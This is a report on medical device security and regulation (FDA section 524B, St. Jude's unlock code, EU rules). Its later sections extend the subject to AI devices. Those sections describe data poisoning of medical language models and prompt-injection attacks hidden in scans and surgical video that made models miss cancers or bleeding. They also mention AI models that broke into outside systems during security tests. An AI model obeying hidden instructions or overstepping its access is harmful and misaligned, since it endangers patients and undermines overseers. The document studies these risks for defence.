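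Adam Shostack, who worked on security methods at Microsoft, thought most engineers could not follow the advice to think like an attacker. On the blog Shostack + Friends (2008), he compared it to telling people to think like a chef when they have no idea how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour. He preferred a step-by-step method that starts from the engineers' own software, which they already know. Microsoft's *the trouble with threat modeling* (2007) describes what happened when ordinary product teams wrote their own threat models instead of leaving the job to a central group of experts. Everyone thought about security early, but the company had to give very detailed instructions because some people had trouble imagining an attacker. Neither account measures how many weaknesses the teams missed.

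### Batteries, cost and software faults

Designers also had practical reasons to leave protection out. According to Fu's MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the battery takes up about half of a defibrillator, and replacing it requires surgery. He said that about 1% of implantations lead to major complications and about 1% of those complications are fatal, which is one death in ten thousand patients. If replacement operations are equally risky, a security feature that forced a million patients to have one extra operation would kill about a hundred. As far as anyone knows, deliberate attacks have killed nobody. A designer would therefore be right to demand good evidence before using battery power for encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them.

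The power required has fallen, however. Siddiqi and Strydis (2019), in *IMD Security vs. Energy*, acknowledge that the industry ignored or postponed security partly because of the energy it required. They measured the energy use of several kinds of encryption on a modern low-power chip. A standard method running on the chip's dedicated circuits used less energy than two lightweight methods running as ordinary software. For a device that communicates for two minutes a day, they estimated little loss of battery life.

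A fuller design uses more energy. *IMDfence* (Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis, 2020) proposed a complete security system for implants and calculated that it would raise energy use by less than 7%. That could shorten the life of a ten-year battery by up to about eight months, which a patient might reasonably object to.

These results can't show what was practical for a defibrillator that went on sale in 2003. But in 2008 Halperin's team had already proposed a partial solution to the battery problem, in which the implant would check a stranger's credentials using energy from the stranger's radio signal. By 2012, two researchers had told GAO that encryption needed less power than before. Other experts said that manufacturers had not adopted the newer technology partly because it would raise production costs.

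*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017), a survey of the field, warns that adding security code to an implant could increase the rate of recalls, and suggests moving the protection to a separate device outside the body. The worry is reasonable, since software problems caused 279 (about 15%) of the 1,845 recalls that Kramer and colleagues examined. FDA officials told GAO that most software-related problems arose in software that had changed since the FDA reviewed it, and that manufacturers often kept older software because they understood its weaknesses better.

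### The emergency access dilemma

The hardest objection to strict security is that a patient may collapse far from home. Doctors may need to change the implant's settings at once, and the patient may be unable to give them a password. Locking the doctors out could kill the patient, but an implant that gives any doctor access may also give it to someone pretending to be one. Siddiqi and colleagues put the patient's safety first, but they point out that an implant that turns off its security in an emergency gives an attacker a reason to fake one. The implant therefore has to distinguish real emergencies from fake ones without the patient's help.

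Researchers have proposed several compromises. The patient could wear a bracelet carrying the key, though a bracelet can get lost or stolen. Alternatively, the device could give access only to someone who can touch the patient for some time. This assumes that a conscious patient would object to a stranger doing so and that an attacker that close would have easier ways to cause harm.

Fu gave the MIT OpenCourseWare audience two examples of protective measures that go wrong in a hospital. A surgeon who has to type a password every ten minutes must take off sterile gloves each time. In the other example, the software in a drug pump detected a memory error and shut the pump down, which its designers had regarded as the safe response. Stopping when something looks wrong is usually harmless on an office computer, but this patient depended on the drug and died.

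Emergency access was nevertheless a weaker excuse than it sounds. Siddiqi and colleagues say that true emergency access does not exist in commercial implants. An ambulance crew is unlikely to know which make of implant a patient has, and can't carry every manufacturer's programmer. In an emergency, leaving early implants open to strangers therefore helped only hospitals that had the right programmer. With most heart devices, staff without a programmer can use a magnet to suspend treatment or switch to a default setting, but so can anybody else who gets close enough.

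St. Jude responded to the dilemma by building a permanent universal unlock code into its defibrillators. The company listed the code as a risk control because it allowed communication in an emergency. It never listed the code as a hazard, although anyone who learned it might be able to use it. The company's procedures required staff to ask whether each risk control created new dangers, and an outside assessment it commissioned in 2014 had identified this danger. FDA objected that St. Jude had never properly estimated the risk and so could not know whether the benefit in emergencies outweighed it. FDA did not say that St. Jude had to remove the code.

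Battery life, cost and the needs of emergency care don't seem to explain the whole record. If designers had considered the risk of attack and decided that battery life mattered more, they should have left some trace of the decision. GAO found none in the files for the defibrillator or the pump, though the manufacturers may have discussed it privately. One manufacturer told GAO that it was now considering malicious intent, which suggests that it had not done so before. None of the three constraints explains the missing port test for St. Jude's monitor, which sits outside the body and would have cost very little to test.

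### Whether the law asked for more

Manufacturers had no specific legal duty to plan for attackers when they designed the early devices, and Congress did not create one until much later. But they did have a general duty under FDA's quality rules to analyse risks as part of design. *Prospect of Internet of Medical Things*, a review article, notes that in 2005 FDA advised makers to consider cybersecurity weaknesses in off-the-shelf software under those rules. The advice was narrow, and FDA told GAO that when it reviewed the insulin pump a year later, its guidance on pumps and software did not call for attention to information security.

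In 2017 FDA relied on the same quality rules to fault Abbott for both the port test and the unlock code. FDA now read the long-standing general duty to analyse risk as covering attackers. A clearer law would probably have brought that change sooner, since companies tend to do the work that a regulator checks.

Some of the most serious findings in the letter to Abbott had nothing to do with attackers, so a missing security mindset can't explain every failure. St. Jude's battery supplier had provided evidence that lithium deposits were short-circuiting batteries and draining defibrillators early. Heart device engineers know this kind of accidental fault well, but St. Jude still mishandled it, repeatedly recording the cause as undetermined and counting only confirmed cases when it estimated the risk. In November 2014 the company told its medical advisory board that the deposits had caused no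 deaths, although FDA found that a patient had already died in a related case. It kept distributing devices with these batteries until October 2016.

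## What regulators now require of device makers

Since 2023, a company applying to sell a new internet-capable medical device in the United States has had to show FDA how it will deal with attackers. This requirement comes from section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, about fourteen and a half years after Halperin's team presented its attack on a defibrillator. In between, FDA relied mainly on its general quality rules and on nonbinding advice to manufacturers.

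### From advice to law

In June 2013, in the earliest security alert listed on its *Cybersecurity* page, FDA urged manufacturers and hospitals to protect devices against cyberattack. In October 2014 it issued guidance on what security information companies should include in an application to sell a device. Companies had asked to keep this information in their own design files instead, but FDA refused, according to Citeline's *FDA Sticks With Premarket Plans In Cybersecurity Guidance*. If FDA had agreed, its reviewers would have had no routine way to see whether a device's designers had considered an attacker before it went on sale.

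A second guidance document, issued in December 2016, covered vulnerabilities found after a device is sold. It distinguished controlled risks from uncontrolled ones, where existing protections leave an unacceptable danger to patients. Congress later used the idea of uncontrolled risk in section 524B to decide which flaws manufacturers must fix fastest.

The statute took effect on 29 March 2023. FDA replaced its 2014 guidance that September, and in June 2025 it issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), which added a chapter on the new law. FDA issued the current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February 2026. It added no technical requirements, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). FDA revised the guidance to update its references after adopting ISO 13485, an international standard for manufacturers' quality systems.

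### What the law compels and what FDA recommends

Section 524B applies to any cyber device, which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technical characteristics that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA treats any device with a USB socket, Bluetooth or another radio link as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to. It also counts short-range magnetic links, so an implant that communicates only through a wand on the patient's chest would probably qualify.

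The statute requires less than the guidance recommends:

| Subject | What the statute compels | What FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time, including coordinated disclosure | Named staff, regular security testing and a timetable for patches |
| Patches | Patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks | Records of the share of vulnerabilities patched and the time taken |
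| Software components | A software bill of materials | A machine-readable list, with the date when support for each component ends |
| Design | Processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security | A threat model, a security risk assessment and diagrams of the whole system |
| Testing | Nothing specific | Four kinds of security testing, including penetration testing |

Coordinated disclosure means that whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the manufacturer and publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. A software bill of materials lists every software component in a product, including those that other companies wrote. With a complete list, a manufacturer can quickly check whether its devices contain a flawed component. FDA had to ask manufacturers to check for Log4j, a program that many products use to record events, in December 2021, when attackers were exploiting a flaw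 in it.

The statute does not contain the word "test", so a manufacturer could in theory comply without asking anyone to attack its device. That would be risky, because FDA decides whether the manufacturer has given reasonable assurance, and the guidance describes the evidence its reviewers expect. A company may try to persuade them with different evidence. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) therefore advises companies to check their practices against the guidance even though it is not binding. Congress also let FDA add binding requirements by regulation, so the agency could require penetration testing without a new statute.

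### The attackers FDA tells makers to expect

The FDA now warns manufacturers against all three of the assumptions that failed in the published attacks. It advises them to treat hospital networks as hostile, and to assume that an adversary there can alter, block or replay messages, rather than rely on closeness for protection. It describes checks that depend on keeping a protocol secret as inherently weak, since anyone who works out the protocol can imitate a genuine user. Marin's team had done this to a defibrillator by 2016.

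The FDA recommends that a device use cryptography to check who sent each message, as a defense against dishonest users. It singles out the links between a pacemaker and its programmer and between a glucose monitor and an insulin pump. It also tells manufacturers not to rely on a common type of checksum for security. Where a false command could cause harm, the FDA suggests that the device also require a physical action, such as pressing a switch.

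FDA has also changed how it wants companies to judge the likelihood of an attack, because past failures don't reliably predict what an attacker will do. In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), the agency's policy analyst Matthew Hazelett told manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could use a given weakness. This still requires judgement, and a company could convince itself that a low score is right, so FDA asks companies to either assume the worst case or provide a written justification.

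The change matters most for minor software bugs. A safety team could reasonably leave a bug unfixed if it appears once in several thousand uses and does little harm. But the FDA points out that an attacker might find a way to trigger the same bug continuously, so it asks manufacturers to review their unfixed bugs again with an attacker in mind.

The FDA also asks what would happen if someone attacked many devices at once. If every bedside monitor on a hospital network restarted at the same moment, the staff could not watch all the patients themselves. Estimating harm one patient at a time would miss this danger.

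Finally, the agency recommends assessing safety and security separately, and checking that a risk control in one does not create a new danger in the other. For example, St. Jude's universal unlock code helped in an emergency, and the company never listed it as a hazard. A security assessment would have had to consider what a stranger could do with it.

### Who should do the testing

The FDA recommends four kinds of testing. The first checks that the manufacturer has built each security requirement into the device. The second checks that the protections work against the threats in the threat model. The third, vulnerability testing, looks for weaknesses, partly by feeding the device malformed input and searching its code for problems such as fixed passwords. The fourth is penetration testing.

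A penetration test report should cover the "Independence and technical expertise of testers", along with the scope, duration, methods and results. The manufacturer should state whether the testers were its own staff or outsiders and how independent they were of the people who designed the device. The guidance states only that in some cases "it may be necessary to use third parties" to make sure that the company deals properly with whatever the testers find.

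FDA asks companies to disclose who did the testing, but it does not require any particular qualifications, number of days or reporting line. A company could comply by having two of its own engineers test the device for a week and disclosing that, although a reviewer might then ask for more. There is a case for this flexibility, because a thermometer with no connections does not need the same testing as a networked insulin pump, and FDA wants the work to increase with the security risk. But the manufacturer makes the first estimate of that risk, and it also chooses and pays the testers.

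The stronger safeguard is the disclosure of test results to FDA. When outsiders do the testing, FDA wants their original report, not the company's summary. The manufacturer can overrule its testers, but it should give FDA its own assessment of every finding, from any tester, and explain why it has left a problem unfixed or postponed the repair. If it postpones a repair, it should say when the fix will come and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it.

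FDA suggests repeating security tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year. It expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so a flaw that a penetration tester could barely use before launch may be usable by many people ten years later. In June 2026, MDIC, a partnership between government agencies and the device industry, published more detailed advice, written with FDA's security experts, on planning and documenting these tests.

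### How the government enforces the rules

FDA's simplest power is to refuse an incomplete application before anyone reviews its substance. In its March 2023 policy notice, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), FDA said it would generally not refuse an application solely over the new security information before 1 October 2023, and would work with the applicant instead. Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*, told manufacturers that FDA would add the requirement to its refusal checklist on that date. Companies have a strong incentive to comply, because they can't earn anything from a device until they have permission to sell it.

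A complete application can still fail if the device's security is inadequate. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA gives the hypothetical example of nursing-station alarm software that is riskier than the older product because it lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate evidence of protection, FDA would probably find the two not equivalent, and the software could not go on sale by this route.

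Once a device is on sale, a manufacturer that breaks the statute's duties on secure design and patching commits a prohibited act and can face legal action. FDA can also issue a warning letter, a formal notice of violations, as it did to Abbott in 2017 under the older quality rules. Devices can also be recalled, which in US practice may mean repairing them where they are. Abbott's recall of pacemakers that year updated their firmware without surgery. In 2019 FDA went further and recommended that patients replace some of Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps with better-protected models.

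Companies that sell to the government can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the United States recover money from a supplier that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and lets a private person bring the case on the government's behalf. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold machines with security vulnerabilities to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that Illumina had knowingly left security out of its software design, given its security staff too little support, and falsely said that its software met recognised security standards.

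Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. No court decided whether the company was liable. *Illumina To Pay $9.8M To Resolve Cybersecurity Qui Tam Case* (Konnath, 2025) described the case as the first such suit over medical device security.

The government's complaint was about what Illumina had sold and what it had said about those products, and didn't depend on anyone having broken into a machine. Most of the sales came before section 524B, so the case was not an enforcement of that statute. Erica Lenore, who brought the case, had been a director at the company and was to receive $1.9 million of the settlement. A manufacturer that ignores its own security staff now has to consider that one of them may have a financial reason to report it. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement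 With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) advises device makers to check that their security claims are accurate, as well as to fix vulnerabilities.

### The European approach

The European Union put protection against attackers into law earlier than the United States. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. The main guidance, MDCG 2019-16, comes from a group of national regulators and is no more binding than FDA's. It treats testing as the main way to verify security, and lists fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing among the methods. Unlike section 524B, the regulation does not expressly require a software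 bill of materials or a coordinated disclosure plan. The European duty is broad enough to cover almost any attack on a device, but manufacturers have more room to argue about what it requires. Before riskier devices can be sold, a private organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence, while in the United States a government agency does so.

### Whether devices have become more secure

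The public evidence is too limited to show that the American rules have made devices harder to attack. The number of security alerts on FDA's list isn't a reliable measure of the number of flaws, because it depends on what researchers happen to examine and which cases FDA chooses to publicise. Of the 18 alerts listed, 15 date from 2017 to 2022 and only one, from January 2025, came after the statute, but the list omits both Medtronic disclosures from later in 2025.

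FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from security incidents in any of the listed cases. That was also its position in 2012, before any of these rules existed, so the lack of known injuries can't show that the rules worked.

FDA may already have better evidence. It recommends that manufacturers record the percentage of vulnerabilities they fix, how long each fix takes to produce, and how long it takes to reach devices in use, and it asks for these figures in applications and some annual reports. If FDA published the totals, outsiders could see whether repairs had become faster since 2023.

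Some company behaviour is encouraging. When Medtronic let outsiders attack its CareLink system at a conference in 2025, it fixed the flaws the same month. A company that expects regulators to examine its disclosure plan has a reason to cooperate with researchers. But Medtronic may have done this without the new rules, and it took from July 2025 to May 2026 to finish fixing its home monitor. The most recent attack on a pacemaker provides little evidence either way about the new rules, because the students used an old implant.

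Old devices are the largest gap in the law. The duties in section 524B begin when a company files an application, so a device already on sale in March 2023 generally falls outside them until its manufacturer seeks permission for a change. Congress preserved FDA's existing authority over the security of older devices but did not extend the new patching duty to all of them. This arrangement could discourage manufacturers from improving old products, since a change may require them to update their security paperwork. FDA has tried to limit that problem by asking for less paperwork when a change is unlikely to affect security.

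Some old equipment can't be fixed with software. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware, and it recommended precautions until they could be replaced. Replacing an implant, unlike replacing a pump, requires surgery. FDA suggests that manufacturers have a plan for transferring a device's security risk to the user when they stop supporting it. It acknowledges that the user may be a patient, who is unlikely to be able to manage a flaw in a defibrillator.

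Manufacturers also object to the burden. They resisted putting security material into applications as early as 2014, and the amount expected has grown since. FDA now recommends at least four sets of diagrams and explanations, covering the whole system, attacks on many patients, software updates, and each function that an attacker could use to cause harm. Preparing them takes specialist time, which a small company may struggle to afford. FDA says that a simple device needs much less, and it classed its 2025 guidance as deregulatory.

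A more serious worry is that FDA mostly reviews documents, and a company can write a good document about a badly protected device. St. Jude had a sound written requirement for its monitor's network ports but failed to test half of it. Asking for test evidence against each requirement should catch that kind of mistake, but not an attack that nobody thought to write down. The quality of the penetration testers is therefore very important.

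### Medical devices that use AI

FDA says its security objectives, such as checking who sent a command and keeping the device available, also apply to devices containing AI. A diagnostic model that receives scans over a hospital network would almost certainly be part of a cyber device, so its manufacturer would need a disclosure plan, patches and a list of components.

The guidance fits ordinary software better than trained models, though. FDA lists "a change to an algorithm" among the changes unlikely to affect security, provided that the software's structure and connections stay the same, and asks for less documentation in such cases. That is sensible for a corrected formula, but a manufacturer that applied the same reasoning to a retrained model could miss a serious change. The new training data may contain examples that an attacker planted, and the retrained model may be easier to fool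 with an altered image, even though every network connection is the same. FDA does not say that retraining belongs in this category, and it reserves the right to consider known security concerns after any change. It would help if the next version explicitly excluded retraining from the category.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer to these problems, since its cybersecurity chapter discusses attacks on training data and on a model's inputs. It is still a draft, though Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. FDA may not meet that goal, as one of the seven documents it hoped to finalise was left over from the previous year's list.

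The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use it (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations representing doctors and hospitals want developers held responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the companies that make these tools are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is strong for deliberate attacks, because a doctor reading a plausible answer is unlikely to notice that somebody has tampered with the model.

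Businesses are more worried about badly judged regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that such regulation could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants FDA not to regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of that software would have no duties under section 524B, even if patients relied on it for medical advice.

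The Chamber supports the paper's basic method, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Both are good measures of how bad a failure would be, but neither measures how easily someone could cause one. Two dosing assistants could receive the same rating even if one accepts text only from a nurse and the other reads any document a patient uploads, where an attacker might hide instructions. FDA could add exposure to attackers as a third measure, or leave it to the security assessment the agency already recommends for devices that contain software.

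## How far the comparison with AI systems holds

The argument for treating AI models like implants has four steps:

1. Domain experts validate a model for ordinary use.
2. Ordinary validation does not reveal what a deliberate attacker could do.
3. Deliberate attacks on such models are feasible.
4. A safety-critical model therefore needs a separate adversarial review.

Researchers have now tested AI models directly, so the argument for adversarial review no longer has to rely on the comparison with devices. There is strong evidence that ordinary validation can miss an attack, but weaker evidence that someone could carry one out in a working hospital.

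### What the best clinical trial tested

Among AI tools that flag findings in images, those for breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The leading breast screening trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each X-ray. With AI, software scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

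*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI was no more than 20% worse.

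The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists ten outcomes, including false alarms, radiologists' workload and cost. None concerns deliberate attack, and the abstract of the 2026 report doesn't mention it. The trial's interim analysis of "clinical safety" examined whether AI reduced the number of cancers found. Radiologists found more cancers with AI (6.1 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.1).

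Results from untouched images can't show how the software handles altered ones, even with ten times as many women enrolled. This is not a fault in the trial, which was meant to test whether AI works for women who attend screening, and presumably nobody was tampering with their X-rays.

Under the trial's design, if an attacker made the software give a dangerous tumour a low score, the woman would lose her second reader as well as the warning mark. One radiologist would still look at the image, which limits the harm.

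Few AI devices have had such a careful trial. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 devices that FDA cleared up to July 2023. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and 323 did not describe a study design. The median sample size, where given, was 300. For many of these devices, it is therefore generous to assume that experts validated them thoroughly, even for ordinary use.

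Some developers acknowledge that they left security for later. In Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven discusses a proof-of-concept phone assistant for people with diabetes that he helped to develop in 2008. He says security and privacy "were not really the focus". He would no longer assume that the patient's phone is a trusted device, because it runs dozens of other companies' apps. That assumption was reasonable for a prototype, but it becomes dangerous when developers carry it into a commercial product without revisiting it.

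### Models that pass their tests and still fail

The clearest evidence that ordinary tests can miss an attack comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an attacker planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. The simulated attack replaced one in every 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model learns.

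Models trained on this text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have had no warning. St. Jude's test of its monitor's network ports had the same weakness.

Alber's team altered the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get false text into a real developer's training data. They also tested a defence that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, though judging from the published scores, about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. Medical experts can contribute a great deal to this defence once somebody has told them what to defend against.

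*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar gap for a model that classifies images of skin disease. The model did well on standard benchmarks but remained vulnerable to deliberately altered images. The study covered only one kind of model and one collection of images, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

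A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in writing. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in the material the model reads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether such instructions could make a model overlook cancer. They ran 594 attacks on four general-purpose models from 2024, using liver scans, skin photographs, tissue slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers.

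| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks required access to the model's input, but not to the model itself. Some of the hidden text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. Such text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models.

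Clusmann's team also tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither defence worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

These results do not measure the danger in hospitals today. No hospital should rely on a model that misses 17% to 41% of obvious cancers when nobody is attacking it. Every patient in the study had cancer, so the team could not test whether an attacker could also cause false alarms.

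Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) later tested that in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, using 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a piece of gauze. The attacks made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there.

Misleading text that stayed on the screen throughout lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across all tasks from 80% to 50%, and o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sometimes included a warning that the on-screen text did not match the video.

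Newer models may resist the attack better. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74% to 22% under the same attack, so Google's later model was clearly an improvement, and developers have released stronger models since. But more reasoning does not reliably help. When Zhang's team asked the models to assess bleeding step by step, one attacked model became more accurate and another became less accurate. A developer would have to attack its own current model to learn how well it resists.

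### Whether an attacker could reach the model

In both image studies, the researchers inserted the hostile text themselves. A real attacker would need access to the scan or video before it reached the model.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined 15 machine-learning devices with FDA authorisation. They searched for known weaknesses in the meters, cameras, phones and scanners that supply the models with data. They judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of the 15, which could cause harm ranging from loss of sight to death.

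The team did this on paper, without attacking any of the devices, and for several products they had to guess what kind of model was inside. Their figure therefore counts plausible routes of attack, not successful attacks. The glucose sensor experiment by Bird's team is better evidence that false readings can do harm, although the patient was simulated.

Some of the same researchers built a tool that automates the search and applied it to five devices. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.2% of the vulnerabilities the tool retrieved were relevant, so more than a third were false leads. A manufacturer could use such a tool to draw up a list of questions, but someone with security training would have to check the answers. The researchers believe few developers of medical models have such training, but they offer no survey to show this.

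According to the same work, medical AI is harder to protect than many other systems because patients and hospitals often connect a model to meters or cameras from several brands after they buy it. The manufacturer therefore can't know at the design stage exactly which equipment will supply the data. Car makers usually put the whole system together themselves, so they should find it easier to list the ways an attacker could get in.

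### How often manufacturers report looking for attackers

Public records rarely show whether anyone tried to attack a medical model before it went on sale. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed FDA's summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025. Of the 519 they analysed in full, 57.6% documented some evidence of robustness.

But a summary could qualify by describing how the device copes with missing data, noisy images or different scanners. Most of the evidence concerned whether the device gives the same result when somebody repeats the test. A manufacturer can provide all of this evidence without considering an attacker. The team had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries it collected because they contained no relevant evidence, so only about 27% of the total included robustness evidence.

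*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" for both a model's resistance to disturbed inputs and its stability in new settings. Because the word has more than one meaning, a hospital that buys a "robust" model should ask whether anyone tested it against deliberate interference.

Mitra and colleagues looked specifically for security work. For more than 65% of the devices, the manufacturer's summary either gave no account of how security risks were assessed or described a method the team considered inadequate. The team develops its own assessment methods, so its standard may be stricter than most. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but recent ones increasingly do.

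These figures probably understate what manufacturers do. A company can put a penetration test report in its confidential application, and publishing the details could help an attacker.

The counts don't cover driving models or record adversarial tests separately, so they can't show what fraction of safety-critical models have had such a test. The FDA could make this much clearer by stating in each public summary who tried to attack the device and for how long.

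### Where a model differs from an implant

Engineers can write down what a pacemaker should do with each command, or which connections a home monitor should refuse. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns in an X-ray show a tumour, so developers train models on examples.

Reviewers of a model therefore have no complete list of requirements to check. They have to search for failures, and if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places. They also need a way to recognise a failure. It is easy to see that a pump has emptied its reservoir, but Clusmann's team needed confirmed diagnoses to know that an answer was wrong.

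Developers can still write some useful rules, such as one requiring that a written instruction inside an image never change the diagnosis. Even for this rule they need a radiologist's help, because some writing on a scan is supposed to matter, such as the letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

Attacks on AI systems can also be much simpler to express. Marin's team had to work out a private protocol before they could send commands to a defibrillator, whereas an attacker can address a vision-language model in ordinary sentences. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) notes that people without access to a model's internals have written prompts that get round the safeguards of commercial products.

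Checking who sent a message, which the FDA recommends for devices, is less effective against prompt injection. A genuine hospital may pass on a scan after somebody has added a hostile instruction to it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs. They doubt that prompt injection will be easy to fix, because a model that obeys a hidden instruction is doing what its developers trained it to do. This difference from devices doesn't apply to software that accepts only an X-ray and returns a score, since it can't follow written instructions. An attacker would have to alter the image in some other way.

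If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can replace it for every customer within hours, whereas device repairs can take months or require surgery. But the replacement model may behave differently from the one reviewers examined, so a quick repair can introduce a weakness that nobody has looked for.

The opposite problem arises when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people use it or delete their old copies. Anyone who has the weights could also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to give harmful answers. The students who took control of a Biotronik pacemaker's firmware raised a similar concern, but they had to be near the device to attack it.

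Finally, a capable model with access to other software might decide to do something its makers never intended, which a pacemaker can't do. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The threat model for such a system should include the system itself as a possible source of harm. Device reviewers have never needed to do this, and reviewers of a simple tumour detector don't need to either.

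### The argument for fixing common errors first

Ordinary errors are common and known attacks are rare, so a developer might help more patients by spending its whole budget on errors. The recall record supports this objection. Lin, Jain and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 AI devices, and software faults caused 75% of the recalls. The faults included wrong doses, reversed images and scans sent to the wrong patients. None of the examples they list involved an attacker.

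*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which covers 903 devices, found that the most frequently reported problems involved users who did not operate the software as the manufacturer expected. That group included only 12 recalled devices, but a clearer screen or better training might have helped more patients than a penetration test.

A review could also do harm by delaying a useful product. In the Swedish trial's interim analysis, AI found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, although chance could explain that difference. If the difference is real, a year's delay in a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would leave about 100 cancers to be found later, and a two-week delay would leave about four. A developer can avoid this delay by running the adversarial review alongside the clinical validation.

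Attacks may be more common than the records show. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), it is unclear how well FDA's injury reporting system captures problems with AI. This makes the number of attacks uncertain, but it is no reason to think the number is large.

A better reason for concern is that one attack could reach many patients at once, as with devices. A fault in shared software could too, but an attacker can choose the most harmful moment and try to keep staff from noticing.

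Defending against attackers can also prevent some accidents. Mitra and colleagues counted more than 1,460 adverse event reports for AI devices between 2015 and 2024, and about 61% of the reported problems involved poor images, inaccurate readings or missed findings. A model that rejects implausible readings could protect patients from a broken sensor as well as from an attacker who sends false readings.

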